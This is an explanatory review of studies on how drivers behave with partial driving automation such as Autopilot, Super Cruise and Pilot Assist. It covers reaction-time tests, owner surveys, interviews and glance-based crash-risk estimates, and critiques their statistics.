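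The statistical evidence is weaker than the published significance levels imply. The model gave each driver a separate baseline response speed but assumed that automation slowed everyone's responses by the same amount. It therefore treated about 56,000 button presses as almost independent evidence about automation, although they came from 30 people whom automation probably affected differently. The overall slowing is large enough that it may well remain significant in a stricter analysis. The claim that practice helped only on the simpler road is less certain, because the interaction supporting it had a p-value of 0.02 even in this lenient model.

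### What a slower button press means

The Utah researchers think drivers gave the road more attention while supervising and so had less to spare for the vibration. If so, the change on I-15 could be either the decrease in workload described in the journal abstract, which sounds like a benefit of practice, or the decrease in attention to the driving task described in the AAA report, which sounds like the start of complacency. Reaction times alone can't distinguish between them.

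Other researchers have interpreted slower responses the opposite way. Vasta and Biondi cite a 2018 experiment by Biondi and colleagues in which drivers did worse on a detection task with automation on, which the experimenters interpreted as a sign of lower workload. Boredom may also slow a driver's responses. In another on-road test they list, 16 drivers reacted more slowly with automation but rated manual driving as more demanding.

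Hand position may also have slowed responses, since drivers had to press the button against the wheel and someone whose hand was resting in their lap had to move it first. This can't easily account for the whole pattern, because drivers in group A of the Volvo trial took their hands off the wheel more with Pilot Assist in the second half of the month, and the same habit here would have widened the gap on I-15.

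The brain recordings are inconclusive. Theta and alpha were the same with and without automation in both tests, but the alpha measure was probably too insensitive to detect modest lapses in attention. It very clearly distinguished driving from sitting with eyes closed and just distinguished the two interstates, but it did not reliably distinguish interstate driving from sitting in a parking lot with eyes open (p = 0.23). A measure that hardly changes between a parked car and a moving one could easily miss a driver supervising somewhat less closely in week six than on day one. The theta result is more informative because theta was clearly higher on the road than in the parking lot.

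### The weeks between the two tests

The same 30 people also took part in a field trial. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, filmed the drivers' commutes and, as a control that the other long trials lacked, told them not to use automation on one randomly chosen day each week. The researchers coded that day and one ordinary day with similar weather, for a total of 297 hours of interstate driving. In the first pass, annotators had tape over the part of the screen that showed whether the automation was on.

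This let the team compare automation with two kinds of manual driving, and the results differed. Drivers texted more and did more secondary tasks overall with automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with the control days, when they were told to drive manually, only radio listening was significantly more common with automation. Signs of fatigue such as yawning and heavy eyelids were also more common with automation than during chosen manual driving, but did not differ from the control days.

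The likely reason is that drivers switched the automation off when traffic, weather or construction made driving harder, and they probably left their phones alone then too. The driving they chose to do manually was therefore largely the hard parts of the commute. This fits what Stapel and colleagues suspected about drivers who choose manual mode.

The control days are also an imperfect match because they include easy and hard stretches, while the automated hours on ordinary days were mostly on easy ones. A fairer test would compare whole ordinary days, including both automated and manual driving, with whole control days, because the days were assigned at random. If automation made people text more, the ordinary days should contain more texting in total. Cooper and colleagues did not report that comparison. A nonsignificant difference among 30 drivers also does not show that there was no difference.

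Drivers' handheld phone use increased over the weeks, both with and without automation. The researchers conclude that people had grown comfortable multitasking in these cars, whether or not the automation was on. Texting was very rare in the first week and much more common afterward, and the researchers think that the low first week could explain the whole rise. The paper's p-value of 0.031, which would suggest that growth in secondary tasks overall differed between conditions, is almost certainly a typo, because the F statistic beside it (1.18) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.31.

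Attention warnings, which in most of these cars depended on steering-wheel force, also became more frequent. Some drivers got about one every half hour and others almost two a minute, and some treated them as a nuisance to silence with light pressure on the wheel. The later weeks include fewer drivers, though, with 30 contributing video in week 3 and only 12 in week 8. The increase in warnings agrees with the month-long Tesla trial, in which first-stage alerts increased by about a quarter.

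Drivers relaxed in both the Utah and Volvo trials, but the results differ on whether automation was the cause. In Volvo groups A and B, secondary tasks increased much more with Pilot Assist than without it. The Utah drivers were heavier users, with automation on for more than 70% of their interstate time from the start. At that rate, a 40-minute daily commute would mean over two hours of automated driving a week, so they may have finished adapting within days, as the drivers in group C perhaps did.

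### Testing experienced drivers in a single session

Experimenters can study the effect of experience without waiting weeks by recruiting drivers who already have it. Naujoks and colleagues did this in 2016 with 32 drivers on a 60-minute drive. According to Vasta and Biondi's summary, the group as a whole did no more secondary tasks with automation than in manual driving, but drivers who had used such systems before did more with the automation on. In a 2018 study of 23 drivers by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, experienced users also spent more time looking at an added task and a tablet with the automation on.

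Averaging newcomers and experienced users together can therefore hide an important difference between them. Neither experiment can show that experience caused this difference, because people who buy and keep using these systems may already have been more inclined to multitask.

Vasta and Biondi pooled 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. On average, mental workload did not differ between manual driving and partial automation, but drivers looked away from the road and did other tasks more often with automation. The workload average combines results that point in opposite directions, such as slower reactions and lower self-rated effort in the same drivers, so it is a poor guide to any one measure. The glance and task results are more consistent, but they overlap with the field evidence already described because the pool includes Dunn and colleagues'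 owners, Gaspar and Carney's commuters and the first ten Volvo drivers.

### What one session misses, and what it does better

A one-session study captures only drivers' early behavior, when they are likely to be most careful. In the clearest example, from Reagan and colleagues, the first two weeks of data alone would have suggested that automation reduces distraction in two of the three Volvo groups. By the second half of the month, drivers in those groups were doing more secondary tasks with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. Similarly, the Utah drivers almost never texted in their first week, which came after about five hours of testing and training.

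Another limit is that a researcher was in the car, and Strayer and colleagues acknowledge that their drivers might have behaved differently alone. This matters less for reaction times and brain waves, which drivers can't easily adjust for an observer.

The main strength of the experiment is that drivers use manual and automated driving on the same road in similar traffic, so a difference between the two can't come from drivers choosing when to use the system. The match in the Utah tests was close but not exact. Each driver drove the two modes one after the other and in opposite directions, which on I-80 means uphill and downhill. Varying the order should even out these differences across drivers.

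Experimenters can also keep the automation on long enough to look for a vigilance decrement. Vasta and Biondi list a 2023 analysis by Biondi and colleagues of a drive of about 160 minutes. Its 71 participants, 25 women and 46 men, match the sample in the first Utah study. Automation made no difference overall, but reactions slowed faster over the drive when it was on. Clips of a few seconds around a takeover would not show this slowing, and few everyday trips last as long.

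Researchers can use a closed track to stage a rare event that naturalistic studies almost never record. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable system for half an hour before the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road, so eye tracking would have classified them as attentive. They appear to have expected the car to deal with the obstacle, which researchers could not have detected from glance data or a button press. Drivers on a track know they are being tested and that a collision won't hurt anyone, so the 28% is not an estimate for public roads.

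Random no-automation days would be easy to add to other long trials, since the cars and cameras are already in place, but drivers don't always comply. In the Utah trial, the researchers had to discard 26 of the 317 control-day videos because they showed the automation in use.

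## What regular users say they do

Many drivers in the on-road studies were new to partial automation or to the car. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), most earlier research covered the earliest versions of these systems. Researchers can use surveys and interviews to reach people who have used partial automation in their own cars for years and to ask for their reasons, which a camera can't record. But the answers depend on what drivers notice, remember and are willing to admit.

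### Three groups of owners in 2021

In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed 604 US owners by phone and online for IIHS between January and November 2021. Of the owners, 200 used GM's Super Cruise, 202 used Tesla's Autopilot and 202 used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 1.0, which requires hands on the wheel but keeps centering the car while the driver steers. People counted as "regular" users even if they used the system only "sometimes", and just over half of each group chose that answer. Many had owned their cars for more than two years, including 59% of the Tesla group, 48% of the Cadillac owners and 30% of the Nissan and Infiniti owners.

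Survey respondents reported how often they did 16 things while driving with the system on and with it off. The table gives the share who answered at least "sometimes", first with the system on and then off.

| On / off | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 49% / 14% | 19% / 10% | 44% / 18% |
| Eating | 65% / 30% | 43% / 34% | 46% / 31% |
| Watching videos | 5% / 4% | 9% / 4% | 20% / 8% |
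| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 44% / 5% | 15% / 8% | 40% / 14% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 54% / 12% | 22% / 10% | 44% / 19% |

Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so its 44% is mostly permitted use, while Autopilot's 40% is not. Drivers in all three groups reported doing more secondary tasks with automation on. Their reports agree with Dunn and colleagues' video of owners and with a newer naturalistic study. *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?* (Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers tended to shift their attention away from driving when Level 2 was on.

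The direction of the differences is much more reliable than their size. In the survey, 38% of Super Cruise users said they groomed themselves at least sometimes with the system on, compared with 9% without it. At least 29% must therefore groom more often with the system on, but only 11% said so when asked directly. For some risky activities, Autopilot users were instead more likely to report an increase when asked directly. Mueller and colleagues say they wanted to compare groups, not to estimate how common each behavior is.

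Some answers are also hard to believe. In the Tesla group, 10% said they slept at least sometimes with Autopilot on, and 6% said they did so with it off. It is unlikely that 6% of Tesla owners sometimes sleep while steering unaided, so some respondents probably answered carelessly or were thinking of drowsiness. Cadillac owners may have been less willing to admit to something like watching videos because 90% of them spoke to an interviewer by phone, whereas two-thirds of the Tesla owners answered online.

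Of the Cadillac owners, 61% were 55 or older, compared with 31% of the Tesla owners. The ProPILOT users texted less than the others even when driving without automation, so part of the difference between the groups comes from who buys each car.

### What owners consider safe

The survey also asked which activities were safe. Again, the first figure is with the system on and the second is with it off.

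| On / off | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texting | 60% / 2% | 14% / 2% | 32% / 3% |
| Both hands off the wheel for more than a few seconds | 52% / 1% | 8% / 3% | 29% / 2% |
| Looking away for more than a few seconds | 76% / 9% | 27% / 5% | 36% / 4% |

Almost nobody thought texting was safe while driving manually, but most Super Cruise users thought it was safe with the system on, and 56% said they could text better with it. These drivers seem to believe that automation removes the danger, which fits Morando and colleagues' suggestion that drivers misunderstand what the system can do.

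This explanation fits Autopilot users less well. While 44% texted with the system on, only 32% considered it safe, so at least 12% texted without considering it safe. Teaching drivers about the system's limits might change the minds of those who think texting is safe, but it would do little for those who text without believing it is safe.

Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPILOT users. Most of the comfortable users meant free-flowing highways, but 43% of those with Autopilot included low-speed local roads. The question was about comfort, so the answers don't show how many people stopped watching.

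Almost half of Autopilot users (48%) and about a quarter of users in each of the other two groups said the car had at some point done something unexpected that forced them to intervene suddenly. Among the Super Cruise users who had to intervene, only 53% had a hand on the wheel the last time it happened, compared with about 76% in the other two groups. Between 9% and 16% of the drivers in each group had been doing something that took their eyes off the road. These figures probably understate how often drivers were inattentive when the system made an error, because a driver looking at a phone may not have noticed a harmless error.

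### Reminders and lockouts as drivers remember them

Most users said they had received an attention reminder: 90% with Super Cruise, 84% with Autopilot and 62% with ProPILOT Assist. The first two figures should be close to 100%, because drivers in GM's logs and the Model 3 trial got a reminder every few miles. Some owners must have forgotten their reminders or never recognized the flashing light as one.

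About four in five drivers who remembered a reminder said they had been doing a secondary task at the time. The survey then asked these drivers whether reminders had changed how often they did such tasks.

| | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does them less often | 7% | 34% | 36% |
| Does them more often | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Did something to stop the reminders and carry on | 2% | 6% | 6% |

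Mueller and colleagues suggest that those who did more had learned how long they could look away before the alerts escalated, which fits the timing that drivers seemed to learn in the Model 3 trial. Even so, 56% or 57% of each group called the reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention. Very few Super Cruise users had cut back, so people may think that reminders help other drivers more than themselves.

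Lockouts were less popular, and 54% of those who had experienced one were at least somewhat annoyed. Among Super Cruise users, 44% said that their system had at some point switched off and would not restart during a drive, as did 39% of Autopilot users. Of the roughly 110 people who said they knew why, 20 described something other than a lockout, such as bad weather or lane centering that stopped because they had steered, so the true rates are probably lower. The 44% for Super Cruise is still fairly close to the 32% of cars with a lockout in GM's logs, which suggests that owners remember lockouts better than reminders. Nine Autopilot users said the car had failed to detect their hands on the wheel.

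### Why Tesla drivers relaxed

For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla drivers by video call between February and June 2022, for an average of 78 minutes each. All had Autopilot and had used it for 27 months on average, and 82% also had FSD Beta, the test version of Tesla's package for city streets and highways.

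| Described with Autopilot | Interviewees (of 103) |
|---|---|
| Less mental or physical work | 73 |
| More driving with one hand | 63 |
| Use on roads it was not designed for | 48 |
| More awareness of the surroundings | 47 |
| Complacency, with eyes off the road | 46 |
| Hands-free driving beyond what the system allows | 21 |
| Mind wandering or falling asleep | 15 |

A single researcher sorted the answers into themes, and some themes came up only when an interviewee raised them. The counts therefore show which experiences were common among these drivers, but not how many of them had each experience.

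In interviews, several drivers said they kept only one hand on the wheel because two hands could turn it hard enough to cancel Autopilot by accident. On video this would look like a relaxed grip, but it was partly a response to how the torque sensor worked. Some drivers deliberately defeated the sensor with objects that made the car register a hand on the wheel. Nordhoff and colleagues treat this as a knowing violation, whereas some drivers used Autopilot on city streets because they had not understood where it was meant to work. One driver said the car did not react when they nodded off because both hands were still on the wheel.

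Drivers said they had relaxed as Autopilot kept performing well, which is consistent with complacency. Some accounts also support other explanations. One driver who read documents with Autopilot on said they used to read a newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, much as Edwin Hutchins predicted. Another trusted the system too much at first and became more careful after hitting debris, as Fridman's team would expect of someone learning the system's limits. A third was talking when a block of Styrofoam appeared ahead, and the car ran over it. The driver did not describe taking over, so the MIT functional vigilance study could have missed a case like this.

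With FSD Beta, drivers instead described more work (25 interviewees), more stress (19) and greater readiness to take over (31), because the software often made mistakes. One counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip. Another estimated giving Autopilot 80% of normal attention and FSD Beta 200%. These accounts support the idea that flaws keep drivers alert. The interviews predate FSD (Supervised) and Tesla's 2023 recall, so they cannot show whether the effect has faded as the software improved. Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert (2025) also report that drivers followed safety rules inconsistently, depending on which of the two systems they were using, but Nordhoff is a coauthor, so this evidence may come from the same interviews.

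The interviewees don't represent Tesla owners well. The researchers recruited them mainly through Tesla forums and social media; 91% were men and 30% were engineers. Tesla had also chosen the FSD Beta users, partly by their safety scores. People who like their cars have little reason to invent misuse, so their admissions are credible evidence that it happens. They may still exaggerate, and nobody can check one driver's claim to have gone 44 miles without looking up.

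### Steering without switching the system off

Newer surveys mostly questioned people other than regular users. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) surveyed the US public about levels of automation. A survey funded by the brake maker Brembo questioned over 1,000 transport specialists, and 30% named misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems (Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026)). Neither provides much information about regular users' habits.

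IIHS surveyed regular users again between August 2023 and March 2024 for *Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024). The 1,260 owners answered online questions about cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way, but Super Cruise and Autopilot did not.

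Owners watched three videos, filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their brand with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. In the third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane. After each video, owners said how many hands they would have on the wheel. The table shows the share who answered "no hands".

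| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centering when the driver steers | Stops | Stops | Stays on | Stays on |
| Clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| Pickup on the lane line | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| Weaving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

According to IIHS, owners of cooperative systems were 40% less likely to keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup (95% confidence interval 9% to 61%) and 48% less likely beside the weaving one (22% to 67%). Both intervals are wide. The difference on the clear road was not significant.

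These percentages compare two small groups. For the video of the weaving pickup, about 5% of owners of cooperative systems chose "no hands", compared with about 10% of the others, so at least nine in ten people in either group said they would hold the wheel. The survey measured willingness to steer separately, and owners of cooperative systems were 26% to 36% more likely to say they would move to one side of the lane, depending on the video. The results therefore do not show that cooperative steering makes drivers 48% more willing to act.

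Even the smaller difference may not come from the steering design, because each design belongs to only two brands, and brands also differ in their alerts, advertising and customers. Ford and Tesla owners gave nearly the same answers about the pickup, so much of the gap comes from Nissan owners, who had also been the most cautious group in 2021. Both comparisons between brands with the same hands-on rule, Nissan with Tesla and Ford with GM, favor cooperative steering, but two pairs are too few to separate the effect of steering design from those other differences.

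The researchers adjusted the hand results for how often people said they drove hands-free in general. This removes some of the differences between owners, but it could also hide part of the effect of cooperative steering if that design encourages people to keep their hands on the wheel in everyday driving.

Alexandra Mueller suggested that drivers may avoid steering because reactivating the system is a nuisance. However, most owners in all four groups believed their lane centering stayed on when they steered. Owners who believe this can't be deliberately avoiding reactivation, although repeated interruptions might still have taught them not to steer. Many owners were also wrong about when they could drive hands-free. About 45% of Tesla owners thought their system let them do so for 30 seconds or longer, while 59% of GM owners thought theirs was not designed for extended hands-free driving.

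A carmaker could test the effect directly by randomly giving owners of the same model one of two software versions, one that keeps lane centering active while the driver steers and one that stops it. If drivers with the first version kept their hands on the wheel more on ordinary trips, differences between brands could not explain the difference.

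## Estimating crash risk from glances when the car is steering

The surveys and field studies do not directly show how dangerous it is for drivers to look away more with automation on. Researchers often rely instead on a finding from manual driving that looking away from the road for more than two seconds roughly doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. Such a glance could be more or less dangerous when the car is steering and braking for itself.

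### Where the two-second rule comes from

The figure comes from the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute filmed 241 drivers of 100 cars around Washington, DC, for more than a year in the early 2000s. The drivers had 82 crashes and 761 near-crashes in almost two million miles. A near-crash is a situation that someone escapes only by braking or swerving hard.

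Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, compared where drivers looked around crashes and near-crashes with where they looked in ordinary driving. They included only events in which the filmed driver was at fault, and excluded those in which another car came from behind. For each event, annotators coded where the driver looked from five seconds before the trouble began (for example, when the car ahead braked) to one second after. For comparison, the team picked 20,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving at random, taking more from cars with more events and none from cars without any, and coded glances in 5,000 of them.

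| Total time looking away in six seconds | Odds ratio for a crash or near-crash | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 1.31 | 0.91–1.89 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.60–1.13 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.65–1.31 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 1.26 | 0.89–1.79 |
| More than 2.0 | 2.19 | 1.72–2.78 |

Each row compares drivers with those who looked straight ahead for all six seconds, and only the figure in the last row differs significantly from 1. That figure rises slightly, to 2.27, if glances at mirrors and side windows don't count as looking away.

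People usually state the rule as a limit on a single glance, but the odds figure of 2.19 is for total time spent looking away from the road. It averages over drivers who took several short glances and drivers who looked away once for several seconds, so it probably understates the danger of one long look.

A larger project, the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), later filmed 3,545 American drivers, who had 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes according to *Crashing Left vs. Right*. *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) used an early part of these recordings to repeat the 100-Car analysis for cases where a driver hit or nearly hit the car ahead. Drivers who looked away for more than two of the six seconds had 2.0 times the odds of such an event (interval 1.2 to 3.2), compared with random clips of ordinary driving.

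NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for in-car devices turned these totals into a limit on single glances. According to Victor and colleagues, the agency drew on the 100-Car results when it advised against devices that require drivers to look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time. Automation researchers have adopted the same threshold. Ebel and colleagues, for example, cited earlier work on crash risk to justify their measure of long touchscreen glances.

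The odds also depend on the choice of controls. *An Analysis of Driver Inattention Using a Case-Crossover Approach On 100-Car Data* reanalyzes the 100-Car recordings by comparing each event with other driving by the same person. The odds ratio for drowsiness rose from between four and six to 38.7, while the ratio for looking away for more than two seconds fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. Victor and colleagues did not see this drop in the SHRP 2 data, where a matched comparison gave 2.1. Part of the 100-Car figure may therefore reflect who the drivers were. Klauer and colleagues found that people who were often inattentive in ordinary driving also had more inattention-related events (a correlation of 0.72), and that drivers with many such events were younger and less experienced.

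Most of the events in both studies were near-crashes. *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and colleagues, 2016) instead analyzed 905 SHRP 2 crashes that caused injury or property damage. The total excludes 628 low-risk tire strikes, according to AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*. Distraction overall doubled the risk compared with alert, attentive and sober driving, according to Likelier, a website that compiles risk statistics. Crashes alone therefore also give an average multiplier close to two, but for distraction in general rather than for glances.

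### Length, timing and history

A single threshold doesn't account for when a glance happens or what came before it. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* (Liang, Lee and Yekhshatyan, 2012) compared how well 24 algorithms predicted crashes and near-crashes in the 100-Car study from the length of drivers' glances, their recent glance history and where they looked.

Victor and colleagues made a similar comparison with the SHRP 2 rear-end events. The best single predictor was the share of time a driver looked away between three seconds and one second before impact (or before the closest approach, in a near-crash). Drivers who looked away for that whole period had 5.9 times the odds of those who looked ahead throughout. Earlier glances away barely improved the prediction once the model included this period.

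The model improved modestly when the team added the average length of the driver's glances and an uncertainty score. The score rises while the driver looks away and falls while the driver looks ahead, so a quick look up between two long glances doesn't bring it back to zero. A driver who glances up for half a second to avoid a gaze camera alert would keep a high score. The researchers chose how fast the score rises and falls instead of estimating these rates, and the score's odds ratios have wide intervals.

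Timing matters because a rear-end crash requires a glance away to coincide with a closing gap. Victor and colleagues found that in the SHRP 2 crashes, drivers typically looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to shrink and looked back too late. Most of these crashes followed glances shorter than two seconds. Drivers usually did not look away while they were already closing in on the car ahead, so they were choosing when to look away and sometimes misjudging it. When Virginia Tech (2006) released the 100-Car results, it also reported that drivers often cannot predict when it is safe to look away.

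A simple calculation shows how short glances can cause most of the crashes even though each long glance is more dangerous. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard. The driver behind avoids a crash if they start braking within the time gap between the cars. If that driver needs one second to react after looking up, every glance may include a period when hard braking by the car ahead would lead to a crash.

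| Length of glance | Dangerous part with a 1.5-second gap | Dangerous part with a 2.5-second gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | None |
| 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

With the shorter gap, even one-second glances are risky, and they are by far the most common kind. With the longer gap, one-second glances become safe, and a four-second glance is five times as dangerous as a two-second one. Real drivers also seem to benefit from a longer gap. In the SHRP 2 sample, drivers who looked away almost never crashed if the gap was more than two seconds when their last glance began.

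ACC can considerably lengthen the average gap to the car ahead, according to a European field trial that Victor and colleagues cite, and it brakes without waiting for the driver. Together, these should remove most of the danger of short glances away from the road. Much of the danger of long glances remains if the system fails to brake, and Morando and colleagues found that long glances became more common when drivers had Autopilot on.

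Glances are a better guide to risk than counts of secondary tasks. In the rear-end data, texting multiplied the odds of a crash or near-crash by 5.6 (interval 2.2 to 14.5), while talking or listening on a phone cut them to about a tenth (0.01 to 0.7). None of the crashes happened during a phone conversation. The estimate for talking or listening is based on few events and may not hold for other types of crash. Still, a study that counts calls and texting together as secondary tasks can't show whether an increase made driving more dangerous.

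### Replaying near-crashes with other glances

Researchers can also ask what would have happened in a particular event if the driver had looked somewhere else. This is a counterfactual simulation. Victor and his coauthors, who included Jonas Bärgman of Chalmers University in Sweden, ran such simulations on the SHRP 2 rear-end events, and Bärgman and colleagues published a paper on the approach in 2015. In outline, a simulation of this kind works as follows:

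1. Take the recorded speeds of both cars and the distance between them.
2. Remove the driver's braking, so that the car carries on as it was going.
3. Draw a glance at random from a chosen set, such as all the glances that drivers made while texting, and place it over the event.
4. Let the simulated driver look up, react and brake.
5. Note whether the cars collide and how fast, then repeat with another glance.

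The share of runs that end in a collision is the event's crash risk for that style of looking, and the impact speeds give a risk of injury. A near-crash that almost became a collision therefore scores higher than one that was never very dangerous. The simulated reactions are based on the SHRP 2 videos, in which drivers braked sooner the faster they were closing on the car ahead and did not react while a collision was still more than five seconds away. Victor and colleagues caution that nobody has yet validated the risk scores.

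An analyst could apply this method to partial automation by simulating the same events twice, once with glances from manual driving and once with glances recorded while Autopilot was on. The difference would be the crash risk added by the longer glances if the car did nothing to help. Accounting for the car's help would require simulating the automation too, including the gap it keeps, how hard it brakes and which vehicles it fails to detect. The result would depend heavily on the assumed detection failures, and carmakers don't publish those figures.

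The choice of events also biases the estimate. The recordings include only situations that became crashes or near-crashes given where drivers were actually looking. When traffic slows a little and an attentive driver eases off the accelerator, no event is recorded, but the same slowdown could end in a crash if the driver were looking down for five seconds. Replaying only near-crashes misses these cases and makes long glances look less dangerous than they are. Rear-end situations also account for only about 29% of crashes.

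### How much safer the automation must be

Longer glances and a safer car pull in opposite directions, and a short formula shows how they trade off:

Relative risk = a × [1 + p_A(R_A − 1)] / [1 + p_M(R_M − 1)]

Here, p_M and p_A are the shares of time that drivers spend in long glances in manual driving and with automation. R_M and R_A are the crash risk during such a glance divided by the risk of an attentive driver in the same mode, and a is an attentive driver's risk with automation divided by an attentive driver's risk without it.

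The lower bracket is the average risk in manual driving, relative to a driver who never takes long glances. If drivers spend 5% of their time in long glances that double their risk, the average is 95% × 1 + 5% × 2 = 1.05. The upper bracket is the same average for automated driving, and *a* adjusts it for the automation's effect on an attentive driver's risk. A relative risk of 1 means that automated and manual driving are equally risky.

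The next table shows how much automation would have to cut an attentive driver's risk to match the overall risk of manual driving. All the inputs are invented, and manual driving stays at 5% of time in long glances with a risk multiplier of 2.

| Multiplier with automation (R_A) | 10% of time in long glances | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | No cut needed | No cut needed | 3% |
| 2 | 5% | 12.5% | 25% |
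| 4 | 19% | 34% | 52% |

In the middle column, drivers take long glances four times as much as in manual driving. This could matter a great deal or not at all, depending on R_A, which nobody has measured well. Researchers can estimate p from video, although published figures such as Morando and colleagues' 22% are shares of glances, not of time. The odds from the 100-Car study and SHRP 2 give a rough idea of R_M.

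The value of a is also uncertain. Speeding well above the limit multiplies crash risk by about 13, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016), so a car that holds a steady speed could lower a considerably, but only if drivers set a legal one. In Dunn and colleagues' data, owners made fewer errors (mostly speeding) with automation on, while borrowers sped slightly more.

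a and R_A also probably vary together, though the formula treats them as independent. Suppose, in another invented example, that drivers meet 1,000 hazards and the automation handles most of them by itself. A driver's attention matters a great deal in the remaining hazards, because the automation can't handle them.

| Crashes per 1,000 hazards | Manual | Automation handles 950 | Automation handles 995 |
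|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Driver in a long glance | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Share of time in long glances | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.8 | 0.28 |

Long glances multiply crash risk by ten in both automated cases, but overall crash risk is 27% higher than in manual driving with the first system and 87% lower with the second. To judge whether a system is dangerous overall, researchers need the absolute risk during a long glance and the share of time drivers spend in long glances, because even a large R_A would not prove it.

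### Why the manual multiplier does not carry over

One objection to assuming that R_A equals R_M is that the multiplier already varies widely within manual driving. In the 100-Car data, Klauer and colleagues found that complex secondary tasks, which need several glances or button presses, multiplied the odds of an event by 4.4 on dry roads but did not measurably raise them on wet ones. The tasks multiplied the odds by nine in parking lots and by 1.6 at intersections, though the intersection figure was not significantly different from 1. Drivers were perhaps more careful in the harder places. Most partial automation is used on highways, so an average over all roads in northern Virginia would be a poor guide even if the automation itself had no effect.

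The same problem affects the timing of alerts. *In-depth Analysis of Crash Risk Associated with Eyes-off-road Duration (2023)* used SHRP 2 data to estimate how the danger of looking away varies by type of road and intersection, to help carmakers decide how long a driver-monitoring system should wait before sounding an alert. SHRP 2 recorded drivers from 2010 to 2013, before lane centering was common, so a timer based on those estimates would suit manual driving better than a car that is steering itself.

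Several effects of automation should make a long glance less dangerous. Lane centering prevents most drifts out of the lane, and ACC keeps a steadier gap and brakes by itself. Victor and colleagues expected strong safety benefits from longer gaps if drivers use ACC in the situations where crashes happen.

The remaining hazards could raise the risk above the manual odds. Drivers may stop shortening their glances on fast curves when the car is steering, as Ebel and colleagues' few recordings suggest. If the car then meets something it can't recognize, such as a stationary truck, the driver notices it late or not at all. The manual odds also come from drivers who chose when to look away, so they would be too low for drivers who had stopped choosing their moments.

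Watching the road may protect drivers less when automation is on. In the test-track experiment by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 28% of drivers hit an obstacle while looking straight at it. In the formula, such crashes would raise a without changing R_A. If this happens on public roads, an analyst who considers only the growth in long glances will miss part of the crash risk that automation adds.

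### Near-crashes with automation on

Counting crashes and near-crashes in both modes avoids the multiplier. The NHTSA study of 120 borrowers is one of the few to do this. Russell and colleagues recorded 5 crashes, all minor and without visible damage, and 66 near-crashes.

| | Both functions on | One on | Neither, above 40 mph | Neither, below 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
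| Near-crashes | 12 | 11 | 7 | 36 |
| Miles | 70,340 | 50,454 | 42,431 | 53,360 |
| Events per 1,000 miles | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

The rates in the first three columns do not differ significantly (p = 0.68). The last column shows why the team separated slow driving. If they had compared the first column with all manual driving, automation would have appeared to cut the event rate by 62%, from 0.49 to 0.18 per 1,000 miles. Almost all of that difference comes from city streets and parking lots, where people rarely used automation.

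The comparison at speeds above 40 mph may still be biased in favor of automation, because the statistical model adjusted for the drivers' age and sex but not for the type of road. The borrowers used automation more on interstates, which have fewer junctions than other fast roads. On the other hand, one of the 13 events with both functions on had little to do with the technology. The driver braked, which overrode the automation, and then hit a toll gate at low speed while trying to enter a lane reserved for buses.

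The study had too few events to detect even a large effect. By an exact calculation that ignores differences between drivers, the rate with both functions on could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 times the manual rate above 40 mph. To have a good chance of detecting a 25% difference in events this rare, a study would need about 3.5 million miles split evenly between the two modes, roughly 30 times what Russell and colleagues had.

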